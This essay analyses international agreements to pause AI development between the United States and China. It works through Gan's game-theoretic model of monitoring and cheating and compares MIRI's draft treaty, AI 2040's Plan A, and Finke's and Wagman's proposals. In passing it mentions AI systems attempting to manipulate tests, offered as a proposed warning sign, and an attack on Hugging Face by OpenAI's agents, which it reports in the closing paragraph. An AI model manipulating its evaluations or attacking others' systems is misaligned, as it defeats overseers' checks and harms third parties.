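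Both states must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. Let *C* be the payoff when both pause, *T* the payoff from unanswered cheating, *R* the payoff when both race, *w* the response window in months, *m* the number of findings a month, and η the cost of each unit of monitoring. Cooperation is possible only if some *m* satisfies this condition for both states:

ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]/*w* ≤ *m* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/η

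The left side is the monitoring needed to deter a state, and the right side is the most monitoring it would pay for. With Gan's payoffs, the logarithm is 0.383. Each state gains 1.5 from cooperating and η is 27, so each would pay for up to 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. The shortest workable window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but inspections would cost each state more than it gained from the agreement.

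Month 18.9 depends on illustrative values, so it isn't a forecast. Gan states that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and chose the monitoring cost as an illustration too. The shrinking window is a more general result because it follows from any growth in compute during a pause.

Some of the assumptions also favor an agreement. A 32% chance of discovery makes a calculating government indifferent between cheating and complying, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. If the leader insisted on no more than a 10% chance of a successful breakout, it would need about 0.19 findings a month even at the start, more than three times the rate either state would pay for. Both states might still race when the condition holds, since each would want to race if it expected the other to.

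The example may exaggerate the danger in another respect. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out a 36-month pause, the follower would overtake the leader. But the leader would still be first to build AI that outperforms all human experts, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The result therefore depends on a temporary lead being valuable in itself, for example because a state could use it to attack.

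### What moves the date

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both states do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's early progress | 2.5 |
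| Follower has as much compute as the leader, but is still six months behind | Never possible |

Cheaper monitoring makes the largest difference, and its financial cost may already be low. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, with perhaps 0.1 to 1% added to the cost of each new data centre. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work alongside a laboratory's employees and question them could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. But Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources and omits the danger that Coe and Vaynman emphasise, which is what inspectors might learn. If a government's fear of foreign inspectors weighed as heavily as the resources spent on monitoring, no agreement could start.

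Equal safety research makes the agreement itself safer. In the simulation, it cuts the chance of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. If the 10% risk in the payoffs falls by the same proportion, pausing is worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, and a window of 5.44 months is long enough. Inspectors would have to check this research too, but the benefit remains unless monitoring costs rise by more than 27%.

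Parity seemed to make agreement easier in the missile talks of 1972, but in Gan's model it makes an AI agreement harder to enforce. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs just 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring. Parity may still make a treaty look fair, but a clear lead gives the leader time to react if the treaty fails. Near equality in missiles was safe because neither side could win by cheating for a few months.

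A higher chance of catastrophe does not always make cooperation easier. At the AI Futures Project's figure of 75%, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting even if it caught the follower cheating, so its threat to end the pause is not believable. The threat becomes believable after six months of safety research, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe is 25%, the threat is believable at once, but the states gain so little from pausing that cooperation ends almost immediately.

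A short pause might still be worth having. In the simulation, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if all danger ends when the first country finishes safely. If the second country's AI stays dangerous until that country finishes too, the pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 79%.

### When the leader expects most of the control

Equal control is an odd assumption for two unequal states. When Gan gave the leader slightly more control, the last month in which an agreement could work fell to 10.8 with a 55% share and to 2.9 with a 60% share. A follower with a smaller share gains less from cooperating, so it is more tempted to cheat. Gan's formulas, taken further than the paper takes them, imply that no agreement can start once the leader's share passes about 62%.

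The next table is also a calculation with those formulas, not a result from the paper. It uses the shares of 0.8 and 0.2 from the earlier numerical example.

| | Leader with 80% | Follower with 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3.58 | 1.42 |
| Advances and the rival keeps waiting | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1.72 | 0.28 |
| Waits while the rival advances | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Findings a month needed to deter it at the start | None | 0.078 |
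| Most findings a month it would pay for | 0.069 | 0.042 |

The leader has no incentive to cheat, because it gets 3.58 from pausing and only 3.2 from breaking away. The follower has to be deterred, which takes monitoring that produces about 0.078 findings a month. That is nearly twice the rate the follower would pay for, and also more than the leader would pay for. Pooling their money would not be enough, because the two states together gain 3.0 from the agreement and the monitoring would cost 4.2.

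These payoffs do not follow the order that Gan's proof requires, in which every state is tempted to cheat and would rather race than wait while its rival advances. Here the follower would rather wait, because it gets 0.6 from sitting out the race and 0.28 from joining it. It might therefore give up even less for an agreement than the table shows.

The calculation still points to a weakness in the plan to widen the American lead first and negotiate afterwards. With a much larger lead, the United States could sincerely want a pause and still be unable to get one, because the pause would offer China too little to keep it from cheating. To get a pause, the United States would have to offer China a larger share under the agreement than China could expect from the race.

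### Three detailed proposals

Proposals that set out actual terms differ a good deal over what to offer each side. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a scenario, Plan A, in which an agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Finke focuses on how an agreement should end.

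| | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A | Finke's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | No large training runs and no research towards superintelligence | Slower progress, then a pause from 2035 to 2040 | A ceiling on the compute used to train a model |
| What the leader keeps | Its existing models and a veto | Control over its own companies | A quick way out |
| What the follower gains | An equal vote, and a leader that has stopped | The leader's algorithms and time to catch up | A slower leader, with a review after five years |

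### MIRI's treaty

The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, a little less than developers used for some well-known models of 2025. Smaller runs above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the banned level at full speed, or about four years at half speed, which is more realistic.

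Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better algorithms would soon undermine a limit on chips. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by two thirds every year. After two years at that rate, the 16 chips could produce in under six months what would once have taken them four years. The clock in Gan's model depends only on compute, so progress in algorithms would speed it up.

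They admit that the treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", but they think racing is worse. They believe that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone, and that even a 10% chance of this would justify stopping. An American president who shared that belief would have good reason to sign. They acknowledge that neither government held this belief in 2025.

The treaty also has a veto problem that Bernard Baruch would have recognised. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, which decides by consensus and must approve any inspection of a suspected secret site. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. If that happened, the treaty would rely on each country's spies and on "protective actions", which range from sanctions to sabotage and air strikes. Other members promise not to treat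 such attacks as provocations. Scher and colleagues argue that stating this openly makes the deterrent clearer and allows the treaty to set limits on it. But any nuclear power would find that promise hard to keep while a rival was bombing its data centres.

Another objection is that the treaty leaves too many chips intact. Monitored data centres could keep running AI for users, so a government that decided to break the treaty would already have the machines. Scher and colleagues concede that destroying the chips and the factories might give a decade or more of warning. They chose the milder version because it lets people keep using today's AI, which makes the treaty easier to accept.

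### Plan A

In Plan A, each country declares its compute, regulates its own companies, and can check what the other is doing. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes an initial halt to all new training, followed by long negotiations. Training then resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, each country would move its chips into licensed data centres open to the other's auditors, using monitoring technology that would take a year or two to prepare. The United States could then account for at least 98.5% of China's chips.

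Applied to the capacity that Chinese companies can reportedly rent abroad, the missing 1.5% would come to about 15,000 H100s, enough for a large secret project by Baker and colleagues' definition. Kokotajlo's answer, as Rodriguez and Cox report it, is that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. This is a good answer while the open projects are advancing, because in Gan's model a follower never overtakes a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. It is weaker during the five-year pause, when the open projects stand still and a covert one could catch up. The pause is also more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example.

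Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, makes the most serious political objection. Plan A would attract China because it offers access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier, but Washington would object to these concessions. If a deal instead kept a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment.

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction, but that does not answer Friedman. A stronger reply is that the concessions are more acceptable to a government that fears the race enough. In the earlier example, the leader accepted an equal split once it put the risk of catastrophe in a race above 41%. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo thinks humans would more likely than not lose control of AI under current race conditions. Plan A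 is a reasonable bargain for someone who believes that, but President Trump has given no sign that he does.

Readers of the announcement also disagreed about how to handle progress in algorithms. One argued that if researchers kept sharing ideas, somebody would probably find a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Kokotajlo's side replied that Plan A includes significant measures to slow such progress, and that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms advance more slowly, and expected this to gain 15 to 30 years. That approach would also allow more time in Gan's model, because secret projects would gain chips more slowly.

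### Leaving the agreement

States want to be able to leave an agreement if it starts to harm their interests, but an agreement that is easy to leave is worth less to the other parties.

| Agreement | Notice a state must give before leaving |
|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty, 1922 | 2 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 3 months |
| START, 1991 | 6 months |
| New START, 2010 | 3 months |
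| Finke's terms | 4 months |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 12 months, and surrender of the chips |

Finke proposes a four-month notice period for withdrawal because a country outside the agreement might buy enough chips to match the leading members and begin building a data centre. The fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months, so members with a longer notice period might still be bound when the outsider was ready to train. If no such outsider existed, Finke would leave out the right of withdrawal.

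Scher and colleagues worry more about members that leave. Their treaty would require a departing member to give up its large clusters and chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable, before the year was over. That country would also remain a legitimate target if it later worked towards superintelligence. They know such terms are hard to enforce, since sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips. Few governments would accept those terms unless they expected never to leave.

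The United States and China would probably want different exit rules. If China gave four months' notice, the United States could be ready to restart before China caught up, as long as China had not begun in secret. If the United States gave notice, four months would help China little, because the United States would still have its whole lead and more chips. China would therefore have more reason to ask for a long notice period and heavy penalties for leaving. America's record of leaving arms control treaties would strengthen China's case.

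Finke would also end the agreement after five years unless the members renewed it. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for continuing development safely, because experts cannot yet agree on them. If the members then rejected those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but Finke recognises that developers who expected the limits to lapse would spend the last years preparing to speed up development once they did. The organisation's conditions are meant to give the members a better basis for deciding than a date, but a government that wanted to race could still refuse both the conditions and the extension.

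### Fixed ratios

An agreement could instead fix the ratio of countries' compute, as the naval treaty fixed battleships at 5:5:3. If it also fixed the totals, it would stop the growth in compute that shortens the response window. Gan's model gives a rough idea of which ratios could work. When the follower relies on its own research, these are the leads needed for an agreement to start.

| Follower's compute compared with the leader's | Lead the leader needs |
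|---|---|
| Equal | 11.6 months |
| Half | 7.3 months |
| A quarter | 4.9 months |

With the American lead at about seven months, a ratio of four to one would be enough, two to one would fall just short, and one to one would fall far short. These figures assume the same payoffs as before, including equal control, and a stock of chips that keeps growing. If the stock were frozen, somewhat more equal ratios would be enough.

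The objection to any unequal ratio is that the follower will resent it, as Japan did, and may refuse permanent second place, as Salib and Goldstein expect China to do. Negotiators could respond by letting the ratio move towards equality over several years. The leader would then have to accept the shrinking window that comes with equality, and trust that monitoring would improve in the meantime. Aarne and Petrie suggest that sealed processors on AI chips could provide guarantees about the balance of power, but the processors would first have to exist in a form both countries trusted.

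### Shared benefits

A leader could keep more of the compute and offer the follower more of what AI produces. Gan's paper does not consider this case, but its formulas can give a rough idea of how much more. Suppose again that a race would give the leader 80% of the control, but the agreement gives the follower a share above 20%. Affordable monitoring can deter the follower from cheating only if its share is at least 30%. The leader needs at least 69%. With less, it would be tempted to cheat, because this follower would choose not to race in response.

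A split of 70 to 30 therefore barely works on the first day, and fails soon afterwards as the follower's window shrinks. If monitoring cost half as much, the same split could last about 23 months. These margins are too narrow to negotiate in practice, but they show why sharing and monitoring belong in the same bargain, because a larger share gives the follower more to lose if inspectors catch it cheating.

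Goldstein and Salib propose the most complete form of sharing, in which the United States and China jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. They argue that the loser of a race could face annihilation in a war, so both countries should prefer an arrangement without a loser. Finke points out that such a project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become powerful relative to any single member. Any country whose participation the agreement required could also hold up everyone else. And American companies would give a rival the knowledge that now keeps them ahead. The best reply is that a joint laboratory solves much of the inspection problem because each country's researchers would see the work from inside, although they would not see a second, secret laboratory in the other country.

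### Small steps and shared warning signs

Scher and colleagues expect that governments would adopt their treaty in stages. Governments would start with joint declarations, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks and hospitals. They would then open secure channels between officials, make confidential annual reports on powerful systems, and give advance notice of large training runs. The training ban would follow only after both countries had tested ways to verify it. The existing statements on human control fit the first stage, and the incident channel resembles part of a later one.

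Small steps let each government see how the other behaves before it risks much, and they fit Fearon's finding that states can concede gradually where they would fight over a large loss. But small steps take time, and Scher and colleagues themselves warn that waiting spreads chips more widely and makes them harder to track. If the follower also becomes less dependent on the leader during the early steps, the response window will be shorter when the serious limits begin. Scher and colleagues reply that governments can do the preparatory work now, such as locating chips and testing verification, without agreeing on any limit.

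Wagman (2026), a former chair of the risk group of the international body against money laundering, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries should negotiate signs of danger rather than a speed for AI development. The signs, agreed in advance, would oblige both countries to slow down or pause. They could include AI doing a rapidly growing part of AI research, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in the use of compute. The leading country would give up nothing on the day it signed, while the other would get a promise that the leader would slow down or pause before reaching the most dangerous systems.

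That promise would probably bind the leader first, since it would normally reach each warning sign before the follower. The leader would then have a strong incentive to argue that the sign had not appeared, and most of the evidence would be inside its own companies. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, so a limit triggered by capabilities may come too late. Wagman's answer is to choose signs that appear well before the danger, and to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice.

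The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which Wagman cites as a reason to act, may already be one of these signs. So far the two governments have agreed only to warn each other about such events.
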